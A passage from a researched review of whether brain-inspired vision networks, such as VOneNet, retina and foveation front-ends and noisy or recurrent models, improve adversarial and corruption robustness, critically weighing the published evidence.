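where *a*ⱼ(*x*) is the activity of unit *j* in one of the network's layers. They fit the weights *w* on some of the images and test the prediction on the rest.

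Brain-Score, a public platform started in 2018, ranks networks by tests of this kind. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes an early version. Monkeys saw 2,560 images, each with one object pasted onto a random natural background, while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. A network's score for each area was the median, across sites, of the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The overall score averaged the results for V4, IT, the timing of neural responses and behaviour.

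The method is lenient in some respects. Brain-Score uses whichever layer best predicts each cortical area, as *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) points out, so a high score is little evidence that the other layers resemble the brain. Researchers also usually fit and test the weights on the same kind of images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* asks whether the predictions hold for other kinds. This matters for robustness because a network could respond like the brain to ordinary photographs but not to adversarial ones.

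### The correlation between V1 fit and robustness

The best-known evidence that brain-like networks are more robust comes from Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*. They used each of 30 CNNs trained on ImageNet to predict how 102 neurons in macaque V1 responded to 450 images of textures and noise, then measured each network's accuracy under adversarial attack. The correlation between V1 fit (how well a network predicted the neurons' responses) and accuracy under attack was 0.85, so V1 fit statistically accounts for about 72 per cent of the variance in that accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.94 when they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images, so the pattern did not arise merely because some networks were better classifiers.

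The attacks were very weak. One of the three kinds could change each pixel value by at most 1/1020, which is a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image and a thirty-second of the common limit of 8/255. Dapello and colleagues chose this strength because it produced large differences between networks without adversarial training. With attacks four times as strong, the correlation was still 0.82. But at that strength most ordinary networks had little accuracy left, so much of the correlation probably reflects the gap between them and three adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

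Without those three networks, the correlation under the weak attacks was still substantial at 0.73, accounting for about 53 per cent of the differences. But several of the remaining 27 networks belong to the same design families, so they provide fewer than 27 independent pieces of evidence.

### What could explain the correlation

The three adversarially trained networks matched V1 better than any of the others, although nobody had trained them to do so. Adversarial training evidently improved both robustness and the match to V1, so the better match could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* supports this reading with a comparison of AlexNets, in which adversarial training improved the match to V1 without any change in architecture.

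A third factor could also produce the correlation among the ordinary networks. For example, a network that relies heavily on fine detail might be both easy to fool and a poor match for V1 cells. Comparing existing networks can't rule this out.

A model can fit V1 well without being able to recognise objects. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* reports that hand-built filters tuned to the orientation and fineness of patterns predict V1 responses substantially better than trained networks do. Dapello and colleagues also found that a fixed set of such filters explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in V1 responses, which is in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained networks. They then tested the causal claim more directly by building these filters into the front of a classifier, a design called VOneNet.

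In IT, the standard score may not reflect a difference in robustness between models. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* compared a ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version of it, and the two predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to create images meant to drive a neural site's activity to chosen levels, and showed them to the same monkey. The two networks' images differed greatly in how well they controlled the neurons.

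A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte recommends a similar strategy. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's summary, very different models can look equally consistent with brain data, so researchers should test them on images where their predictions differ.

### Surveys of more networks

Later surveys found a weaker link. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2026) compared 144 networks on 105 Brain-Score benchmarks and measured their robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy among the networks each average score accounts for. "Engineering" benchmarks measure accuracy on clean, distorted and unfamiliar images.

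| Average score | Pixel limit 0.25/255 | Pixel limit 0.5/255 | Pixel limit 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The smallest limit is the same as in Dapello's weak attacks. At the largest limit, none of the three averages had a statistically significant relationship with robustness.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Under the strongest attack, the neural benchmark with the highest positive correlation measured how well a network predicts V2 responses to textures, while benchmarks based on fMRI tended to have negative correlations. Hoak and colleagues concluded that particular kinds of brain likeness do predict robustness. But 105 benchmarks and three attack strengths give 315 correlations, and about 16 of those would be significant at the 5 per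 cent level by chance if no benchmark were related to robustness. The promising benchmarks therefore need testing on new networks.

Hoak and colleagues also found that the robust networks had similar profiles across the benchmarks, whereas the fragile ones varied widely. They took this as a sign that specific forms of alignment lead to robustness. But their sample included adversarially trained networks, and that training could have produced both the similar profiles and the robustness.

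More accurate networks can also be less brain-like. Among early deep networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet better predicted IT activity. Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, found in three experiments that this trend had reversed. Using recordings that map which parts of a picture drive IT activity, they also found that the more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the more its preferred features differed from those that IT encodes.

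This trend suggests that some kinds of robustness may not require matching IT. By 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks classified most sets of distorted images more accurately than people did. If those gains came while the match to IT was getting worse, something else must have produced them, such as much larger training sets.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) measured likeness to people differently, by whether a network and a person judge the same pictures to be similar. They compared this with how well the network learned new categories from a few examples. Their theory predicted a U-shaped relationship, with moderately aligned networks doing worst, and their results for 491 vision models agreed with it.

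A simple calculation shows how a U-shape can arise. Suppose a person and a network each decide which of two pictures is more like a third. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, the network's answer provides about 0.53 bits of information about the person's. If they agree half the time, it provides none. If they agree only 10 per cent of the time, it again provides about 0.53 bits, because reversing the network's answer gives the person's answer 90 per cent of the time.

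The most human-aligned models in Sucholutsky and Griffiths's survey also performed better under distribution shift and on "natural adversarial" images, unaltered photographs that fool classifiers. Neither test measures resistance to computed perturbations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths concluded that human alignment is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Hoak's straight-line fits do not contradict this result, because they would largely miss a U-shaped relationship.

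### What makes a network brain-like

Even if brain likeness made networks more robust, engineers would still need to know how to produce it. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested 32 networks for 15 properties known from psychology and neuroscience. One is Navon's preference for global form. Another is Weber's law, which says that people notice a change according to its size relative to the original, so an extra centimetre is more obvious on a short line than on a long one.

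No network had all 15 properties. Architecture, training images and training method were varied separately, and architecture had the strongest effect. For example, only plain ViTs came close to people's preference for global form. The factors also interacted. ViTs followed Weber's law when trained on scenes or faces, but not when trained on ImageNet.

Rajesh and colleagues combined the properties into one score for how brain-like a network is, and adversarial training lowered it. A ResNet-50's score fell from 0.127 to 0.113, and a ViT's fell from 0.131 to 0.092, the lowest of all 32 networks. They advise against using the combined score as a target because it weights the properties somewhat arbitrarily. Still, adversarial training can improve a network's match to V1 while worsening its match to other features of human vision, so "brain-like" is too vague a description to predict robustness.

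*A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 models by how well they predicted human brain responses, and reached a different conclusion about causes. CNNs and transformers did about equally well when other factors were the same, and the choice of training images had the largest effect. The two surveys are compatible if architecture affects specific perceptual effects more than it affects the overall fit to brain activity, and neither survey measured robustness.

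### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

The argument for copying the brain depends on the assumption that primate vision is robust because its neurons are robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* by searching for adversarial image perturbations that change the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

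An attacker can calculate the gradient of a network but not of a brain, so the group used a network as a stand-in. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and added an output for each of 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They calculated small image changes that should raise or lower the response at each site, showed the monkey the original and altered images, and retrained the network on the responses. They repeated this over six days, and the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

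For each site, they measured

sensitivity = (average over images of the largest change in response within the limit ε) / σ,

where ε is the overall length of the image change and σ is how much the site's response normally varies from one unaltered image to another. Dividing by σ allows a comparison between neurons, which fire a certain number of times per second, and network units, whose activity has no natural scale.

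On average, attacks changed the responses of units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive still. The attacks on the brain relied on an imperfect model, whereas those on the networks used their exact gradients. Better attacks could only make the IT sites look more sensitive, so the true gap between them and the adversarially trained units may be larger.

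The perturbations were small by human standards. The IT sites responded to changes of length 1, while turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73. When the group asked people whether two briefly shown images were identical, people detected changes of length 1 with 51 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent.

Slightly larger changes could overturn a site's apparent preference for a category. At one site, a change of length 2.5 made pictures of dogs, its least preferred category, drive it as strongly as pictures from its most preferred category. On average, this took a length of about 4. At length 10, the altered images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The altered images usually did not look like those categories.

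These results weaken the argument that copying neural representations must bring robustness. If a network's units behaved exactly like these IT sites, they would be no more stable than the units of an adversarially trained network. Copying the sites could still improve on ordinary training, since they were far more stable than the units of the standard ResNet-50. The evidence comes from only 21 sites, which the group attacked one at a time.

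### How perception could still be robust

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for how perception can seem robust when IT neurons are so sensitive. Perception may seem more robust than it is because researchers have searched for its weaknesses less thoroughly than for those of networks. Or the brain may correct the neurons' errors, either by combining the activity of many IT neurons or in a later area that reads it.

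Combining the responses of many neurons could be enough to stop an attack on any one of them. If a later area averages the responses of 100 neurons, a perturbation that moves one neuron by its full normal range and leaves the others alone moves the average by only 1 per cent of that range. An attacker who targeted the average might find a perturbation that moves many neurons together, but the group did not try this. In networks, too, a classifier's decision can be more or less stable than its individual units.

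Earlier attempts to fool people and monkeys used large image changes. Guo and colleagues note that one used changes of length 21 to 43, and another, on people who saw the images only briefly, used changes of about 49. Above a length of about 20, an attacker can paste in another object. Ordinary networks were almost always wrong under Dapello's stronger attacks, one of which had a length of only 0.6. The known gap in behaviour between primates and networks is therefore very large, but an attack on people as thorough as the attacks on networks might narrow it.

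### Predicting the network from the brain

A network can predict brain activity well and still contain many signals the brain lacks. If 300 of a network's 1,000 units carry the same signals as IT neurons and the other 700 carry something else, the weights fitted to predict those neurons can ignore the 700, and the network gets an excellent score. Its classifier may still use the 700, and an adversarial perturbation could work entirely through them.

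*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used recorded IT neurons to predict each network unit, rather than using the units to predict the neurons. Networks that explained about half of the variation in neural responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predictions between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the test used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, and another 300 showing the same objects in styles such as outlines and drawings. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026.

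The comparison between monkeys makes it less likely that the asymmetry is an artefact of the method. But electrodes sample only a tiny part of IT, so some of the unpredictable units could correspond to unrecorded neurons. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar also found that the units that best matched IT predicted human and macaque recognition performance better than the worst-matched units did. They list adversarial robustness among the factors that influence reverse predictivity, but this does not show that removing the unmatched units would make a network robust.

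Training can reduce the mismatch. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a penalty that concentrated a ResNet-50's activity in fewer independent patterns. The share of variation in the network's units that IT neurons could predict rose from 12 to 29 per cent. To combine the two directions, they used

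2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse),

which rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. They describe the loss in forward fit as modest, but by this formula their rounded figures imply that it fell to about a third, from somewhere around half. The penalised network was easier to predict from the brain and worse at predicting it. They evaluated only these fits to IT, so whether the change also affects robustness remains an open question.

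### Motion without appearance

In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 IT sites while two monkeys watched 300-millisecond video clips. They compared the responses with those of ordinary networks that process single frames, recurrent networks that feed activity back into themselves, and networks trained on video. The video networks predicted the later part of the neural response modestly better than the others, and the recurrent networks did no better than the ordinary ones.

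The researchers then trained a decoder, a small program that reads the direction of an object's motion from neural or network activity. They trained it on natural videos and tested it on versions in which random pixels moved as the object had moved, with no shape or texture left. The decoder still worked on IT activity, but its accuracy fell to chance on activity from the video networks.

Removing an object's appearance is a severe distribution shift, and IT activity supported generalisation across it where the networks' activity did not. Brain-inspired design could therefore improve robustness more than the surveys suggest. If current networks can predict IT fairly well without sharing this ability, the weak relationship between their brain scores and their robustness is little evidence of how robust a closer copy would be. But decoding motion is a different task from naming objects, and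 Guo's recordings suggest that even an exact copy of IT's individual neurons would still be sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

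## Experiments that build early vision into a network

Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet, whose parts they could remove one at a time, to test whether a closer match to V1 makes a classifier more robust. Other groups have since tried modelling the retina, the loss of detail away from the centre of gaze, and other kinds of neural noise.

Published results give gains in accuracy either in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting value, and it isn't always clear which. If accuracy on damaged images rises from 40 to 44 per cent, the gain is 4 percentage points, or 10 per cent of the starting value.

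### How VOneNet processes an image

VOneNet replaces the first block of a standard CNN with the VOneBlock, a model of V1 whose weights stay fixed while the later layers are trained as usual.

The VOneBlock begins with a bank of Gabor filters, the standard mathematical description of what V1 cells respond to. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges:

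*G*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−*u*²/2σ_u² − *v*²/2σ_v²) × cos(2π*fu* + φ).

Here *u* is the distance across the stripes and *v* the distance along them, *f* is the number of stripes per unit of distance, the two σ's set the size and shape of the patch, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Dapello and colleagues drew the orientations, stripe frequencies and sizes at random from the ranges and proportions that physiologists had measured in primate V1. The resulting filters are much more varied than those a CNN normally learns in its first layer. The network applies each of the 512 filters to one colour channel on a grid of 56 by 56 positions.

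Half of the 512 channels then act as simple cells and half as complex cells. Let *a* be a filter's output at some position, and let *b* be the output of the same filter with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Up to a constant factor, the responses are

- simple cell: max(0, *a*)
- complex cell: √(*a*² + *b*²).

Suppose a striped pattern lines up exactly with the filter, so that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Both cells respond with 1. If the pattern slides sideways by a quarter of a cycle, *a* becomes 0 and *b* becomes 1 or −1. The simple cell stops responding, while the complex cell still responds with 1. This is the tolerance to position that Hubel and Wiesel found in complex cells.

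The last stage adds noise. A real neuron doesn't fire the same number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture, and in V1 the variance of the count is roughly equal to its average. VOneNet imitates this by turning each response *r* into

*r* + √*r* × *z*,

where *z* is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn separately for every unit. The responses are first scaled to match those of monkey neurons over 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324 spikes. At that level the standard deviation of the noise is √0.324, or about 0.57, so the noise is typically larger than the signal. Later layers can't rely on any single unit, but they can average over many. Across 100 units with this response, the standard deviation falls to 0.057. The noise stays on both in training and in use.

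A small trained layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the CNN expects.

### Accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images

Dapello and colleagues compared a VOneNet based on ResNet-50 with a standard ResNet-50 and two versions that other researchers had trained to be robust. One was adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255 per pixel. The other was trained on Stylized ImageNet and on images with deliberately disruptive noise. The attacks used the network's exact gradients and changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, or stayed within comparably small limits on the total change.

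| ResNet-50 version | Clean images | Common corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Stylised images and noise | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

According to the abstract, VOneNets outperform their base networks by 18 per cent and the best earlier methods by 3 per cent. Both figures are percentage points on the average of the last two columns, accuracy under attack and on common corruptions. VOneNet's average is 45.6 per cent, against 27.6 for the ordinary network, a relative gain of 65 per cent. Nearly all of the gain comes from the attacks, where accuracy rose by 34.7 points. On common corruptions it rose by 1.2 points, a relative gain of 3 per cent.

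VOneNet has the highest average score, although it doesn't lead in any column. Each trained defence does well on the kind of damage it was trained for but gains little or nothing on the other, which lowers its average. VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training against these attacks, and it lost 3.9 points on clean images, compared with 13.2 for adversarial training. It also needed no altered training images. The VOneBlock raised accuracy under attack in AlexNet and a version of CORnet too, so the effect doesn't depend on one design.

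### Removing one component at a time

To find out which parts of the VOneBlock matter, Dapello and colleagues built six variants, each with one feature removed or altered, and trained each on ImageNet. The table gives the change from the full VOneNet in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Clean images | Common corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn evenly, not as measured in V1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
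| No filters for fine stripes | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| No filters for coarse stripes | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| No noise | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |

Noise has by far the largest effect. Without it, VOneNet's accuracy under attack is 20.5 per cent, only about 4 points above the ordinary ResNet-50. But the V1 filters matter too. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, which lacks those filters, its robustness improved by less than half as much as VOneNet's.

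The noise reduces robustness to common corruptions. The noiseless version scores 41.5 per cent, 2.7 points above the ordinary network, and adding noise removes more than half of that gain. There is a similar trade-off with filters that detect fine stripes, meaning those with more than two cycles per degree of visual angle, or that repeat more often than every 14 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Removing these filters helps with noisy and blurred images but reduces clean accuracy and resistance to attack.

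In the ablations, the VOneBlock predicts the responses of real V1 neurons about equally well with and without noise, yet the two versions differ by 30 points under attack. So despite the correlation that motivated VOneNet, a network's V1 fit, at least as researchers usually measure it, can't be what determines its robustness.

### Is the gain real?

Random noise can cause gradient masking, so Dapello and colleagues wrote the noise in the form given above, which lets the gradient pass through *r* while *z* is held fixed, and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step of the attack. They also confirmed that more attack steps lowered accuracy further, and that accuracy fell to zero as they raised the limit on the perturbation.

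The most convincing check was to train the network with the noise on, then switch it off for the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. Noise could not have interfered with the attack, so this part of the gain must come from what the later layers learned.

The main comparison tested this robustness only up to a limit of 1/255 per pixel, an eighth of the usual 8/255. Suppose a change of 1/255 is enough to overturn every correct answer from an ordinary network, and a defence quadruples the change needed for each image. At 1/255 the defended network may do far better than the ordinary one, but at 4/255 both have an accuracy of zero. Without a test at larger limits, a reader can't distinguish this modest improvement from a defence that would hold at 8/255.

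In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on VOneNet and three other designs: one that samples images like a retina, one that uses feedback connections, and one trained to have activity similar to that in mouse V1. They attacked the networks with APGD, a strong gradient-based method, at perturbation limits from 0.25/255 to 8/255, and adapted the attacks to get around gradient masking. Robust accuracy was at least 3 per cent lower than the designs' inventors had reported.

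At the small perturbation limits, the four designs did about as well as adversarially trained versions of their base networks, and sometimes better. At 4/255 and 8/255, they did worse. The biological designs made the networks harder to fool, but over a narrower range of perturbation sizes than adversarial training does.

Machiraju and colleagues also measured accuracy on common corruptions, using CIFAR-10 for three designs and ImageNet for VOneNet.

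| Design | Ordinary base network | Base with adversarial training, 4/255 | Base with adversarial training, 8/255 | Brain-inspired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina-like sampling | 66.9% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Activity matched to mouse V1 | 72.3% | 80.0% | 74.8% | 70.6% |
| Feedback | 67.5% | 76.9% | 73.4% | 77.9% |
| VOneNet | 38.1% | 31.1% | 23.2% | 38.2% |

According to the abstract, brain-inspired models beat adversarially trained ones on common corruptions. VOneNet clearly does, but the retina-like design only matches the milder adversarial training, and the mouse-V1 design does worse than both kinds of adversarial training and its own base network. VOneNet beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 0.1 points, even less than the 1.2 points in the original paper.

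That tiny average combines large gains and losses. VOneNet was 12.8 points better than its base on pixelated images and 7.4 points better on images blurred as if by frosted glass, but 13.0 points worse in fog and 8.5 points worse at low contrast. The noise formula may explain the losses. If fog halves a unit's response, the standard deviation of its noise falls only by a factor of √2, so the signal becomes weaker relative to the noise. Machiraju and colleagues say that brain-inspired models in general perform excellently on fog and contrast, but their results for VOneNet show the opposite.

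### Do the filters have to match V1?

Fixing the first filters may help even without a detailed model of V1. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2022), in *Biological Convolutions Improve DNN Robustness to Noise and Generalisation*, put fixed banks of biological filters, chiefly Gabor filters, at the front of CNNs. The networks tolerated noise better, and the abstract reports accuracy gains of around 20 to 35 per cent on new kinds of test image. It is unclear from the abstract whether these gains are relative. Because the filters are fixed, they restrict what the network can learn rather than acting as a soft prior. The researchers argue that this stops the network from learning to depend on details that happen to predict the training labels.

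Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested whether the exact mix of filters matters. They built two noiseless VOneNets from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and trained them on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The filter properties in one network followed the distributions measured in primates, while each property in the other was drawn evenly and independently from the same range.

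On corrupted images, the version with measured properties was 7.85 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than an ordinary ResNet-18. The evenly sampled version was 8.72 per cent less accurate than the version with measured properties, also in relative terms, and did worse on all 15 types of corruption. Its accuracy was therefore about 1.0785 × 0.9128 = 0.98 times the ordinary network's, so Gabor filters alone brought no benefit. The original VOneNet shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with sampling evenly having removed 1.1 points of its 1.2-point advantage on corruptions.

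Independent sampling produces filters with combinations of properties that are rare in V1, such as very fine stripes in a very small patch. These filters respond strongly, and in the evenly sampled network they had the most influence on later layers. In the other network, filters with larger patches and somewhat coarser stripes had the most influence. The later layers gave similar weights to similar filters in both networks, so the difference in influence came mainly from which filters each network contained.

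The word "necessary" in the title is too strong for this experiment, which compares the biological mix with only one alternative, and that alternative contains many odd filters. A mix that left out the odd filters but otherwise ignored biology might do just as well. The result also applies only to corruptions. Under attack, the original VOneNet did no worse with evenly sampled filters.

### Adding a retina

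Before a signal reaches V1, it passes through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) introduces a fixed model of these stages called the RetinaBlock. A network with only the RetinaBlock is called a RetinaNet, and a network with the RetinaBlock followed by the VOneBlock is called an EVNet.

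The RetinaBlock first adapts to light. It expresses each brightness value relative to the local average:

(brightness − local average) / local average.

A spot of brightness 60 on a background of 50 gives 0.2, and so does a spot of 120 on a background of 100, so doubling the illumination doesn't change the result. The next step applies difference-of-Gaussians filters, which subtract a broad average around each point from a narrow one and so respond to spots and edges but not to even surfaces. Three channels compare colours, such as red against green, and imitate the retina's midget cells. A fourth ignores colour and imitates the retina's parasol cells. Its final step divides the response by the local contrast, so that faint and strong patterns give similar outputs.

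Piper and colleagues trained each design four times on Tiny ImageNet with two back-ends, ResNet-18 and VGG16. The table shows the gain in accuracy on corrupted images relative to the ordinary version of the same network.

| Front-end | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| RetinaNet | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| EVNet | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures, 12.3 per cent for RetinaNet and 18.5 per cent for EVNet. All these figures are relative gains, so they are larger than the gains in percentage points. If the ordinary network classified 30 per cent of the corrupted images correctly, a relative gain of 18.5 per cent would raise that to 35.6 per cent, an increase of 5.6 percentage points. EVNets also lost 3 to 4 per cent of their accuracy on clean images, again in relative terms.

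Both front-ends together did better than either alone. With ResNet-18, the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two blocks' effects partly overlap. With VGG16, it was larger than the sum, so the size of the benefit depends on the network that follows. Piper and colleagues attribute the RetinaBlock's contribution to tolerance of changes in brightness and contrast. It could therefore help with VOneNet's weakness in fog, although they didn't isolate the effect of each step. They tested only common corruptions, not adversarial perturbations.

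### Foveation

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, called the point of fixation. Resolution falls steadily with distance from that point, which is called foveation. An ordinary CNN receives every part of a photograph at the same resolution.

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy and colleagues (2020) gave CNNs this uneven sampling and receptive fields of several sizes at each location. They reported that both features improved robustness to small adversarial perturbations, and that gradient masking didn't explain the result. Their model is the retina-like design that Machiraju and colleagues re-tested, which held up at small perturbation limits but fell behind adversarial training at large ones.

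On common corruptions it beat its base network by 8.6 points, a relative gain of 13 per cent. The largest gains were 25.6 points on glass blur, 19.0 on pixelation and 17.5 on zoom blur. It did slightly worse than the base network on fog. Showing most of each training picture at low resolution also trains a network on blurred images, so part of this gain may come from the altered training data and not from anything specific to the retina.

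In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Shah, Kashaf and Raj proposed that human vision is robust partly because people constantly see blurry images at the edge of their visual field. Their method, R-Blur, blurs a picture and weakens its colours according to the distance from a chosen fixation point. Networks trained on these pictures were more robust to adversarial attacks and common corruptions. The abstract reports up to 25 per cent higher accuracy on perturbed images, but does not make clear whether this is a relative gain or percentage points.

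Blurring removes fine perturbations and leaves coarse ones, so an attacker has fewer to choose from. Suppose a network receives only the average of each 4 by 4 block of pixels in the periphery, and an attack raises or lowers each pixel by ε. If the signs are random, the average changes by about ε/√16, or ε/4. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can change all 16 pixels in the same direction, which changes the average by the full ε. Testing with an attack designed for an ordinary network will therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit of blurring.

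*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) studies two existing systems, GFNet and FALcon, that classify a picture from a series of low-resolution glimpses at different fixation points. These systems were two to three times as robust as a standard CNN under "black box" attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the system under test. Perturbations from another network may become much less effective when the system crops and shrinks the picture. The experiment therefore shows that glimpses help against an attacker who doesn't know about them, but it is much weaker evidence that they help against one who does.

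### Why noise might help

Noise gave VOneNet most of its protection against attacks. Without noise, an image corresponds to a single point in the space of a layer's activity, and an attacker only has to push that point across a boundary. Noise spreads this point into a cloud. If an attack moves the centre of a normally distributed cloud by half a standard deviation, the old and new clouds still overlap by about 80 per cent, so the probability of any given answer can change by at most 20 percentage points, whatever the later layers do. The clouds of different classes also spread into each other, which helps explain why noise lowers clean accuracy. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) studied this link between noise and the geometry of a network's activity.

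The direction of the noise matters too. For example, an attack might always raise two units by the same amount. If each unit has independent noise with a variance of 1, their joint response has a variance of 1 in every direction. If the noise is perfectly correlated, each unit still has a variance of 1, but the joint response has a variance of 2 along the attack's direction and 0 at right angles to it.

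In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a small CNN that classifies pictures of clothing. They recorded how an attack or a type of corruption changed the activity of one layer, then added noise with the same variances and correlations to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. They kept the average variance per unit the same in each comparison. Under a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, accuracy was 54 per cent with the correlated noise, 37 per cent with noise that matched only the variances, and 26 per cent with independent noise of equal variance in every unit.

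For motion blur, the correlated noise raised accuracy from 30 to 64 per cent, whereas the two uncorrelated kinds made no difference. This fits VOneNet's results, since its noise is independent between units and does nothing for common corruptions. But the noise that helped against one corruption mostly failed against others, so it acted less like a general human-like bias than like a fix for one kind of damage. Noise modelled on one attack did help against other attacks. However, correlated noise had a much smaller advantage against Square, which doesn't use gradients, possibly because the noise partly obstructs attacks that do.

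### Noise and feedback

In October 2026 the Hertie Institute for Clinical Brain Research in Tübingen announced a study in the journal *Patterns* by Antonino Greco, Markus Siegel and colleagues. According to the announcement, carried by idw as *Brain research* (2026), random fluctuations make artificial vision more reliable when a network also has feedback. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the main experiment.

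The group trained small three-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Each network processed a picture for ten time steps, and half of the networks had feedback from the top layer to the bottom one. All the networks had about 1.6 million weights. The noise was dropout, a standard training technique that turns off units at random, here with a probability of one half. The group trained ten networks for each combination of feedback and dropout, so differences between the combinations are unlikely to reflect one lucky run.

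Networks with both feedback and dropout were best at recognising pictures with random pixel noise, but feedback without dropout made the networks worse. The combination also did best under adversarial perturbations, although feedback without dropout gave some benefit at the higher strengths. Greco and colleagues argue that dropout stops units from relying too much on each other but makes their activity more erratic, and that feedback from the top layer steadies it.

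This noise is in every layer of Greco's networks, while VOneNet adds noise at one stage. Dropout turns a response *r* into either *r* or 0, so its standard deviation is *r*/2, in proportion to the response. VOneNet's noise has a standard deviation of √*r*, which makes weak responses relatively noisier. VOneNet also keeps its noise on after training, whereas Greco's group used dropout only during training. *Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the published version, reports that leaving dropout on during testing lowered accuracy in every type of network.

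Both studies nevertheless suggest that noise helps mainly by changing what a network learns, since VOneNet kept most of its advantage with the noise switched off. Their results differ on which noise is useful. According to Maier, when Greco's group replaced dropout with Gaussian noise, the kind VOneNet uses, the networks were less robust and feedback no longer helped. This doesn't directly contradict the VOneNet results, because VOneNet's noise varies with the response and is added after fixed V1 filters. But it counts against the broad claim that brain-like randomness makes networks robust, since dropout is an engineering technique that only loosely resembles neural firing.

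The evidence on attacks is also much weaker than VOneNet's. Greco and colleagues computed the perturbations in a single step on a separate two-layer network, then showed the altered pictures to the networks under test. They allowed changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, or about 13/255, which is a much larger limit than 1/255, but an attack that uses a network's own gradients over many steps can do far more damage within a much smaller limit. The test with random noise also has a weakness, because the networks received a fresh sample of noise at each time step. A network that averaged over all ten steps could reduce the noise by a factor of about three, whereas a single noisy photograph contains only one sample of noise.

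## Experiments that build in object parts and category trees

VOneNet and EVNet copy the earliest stages of the processing hierarchy. Other groups have built in the part-whole hierarchy, by making a network detect an object's parts before classifying the object, or the category hierarchy, by making it predict "animal" before "terrier".

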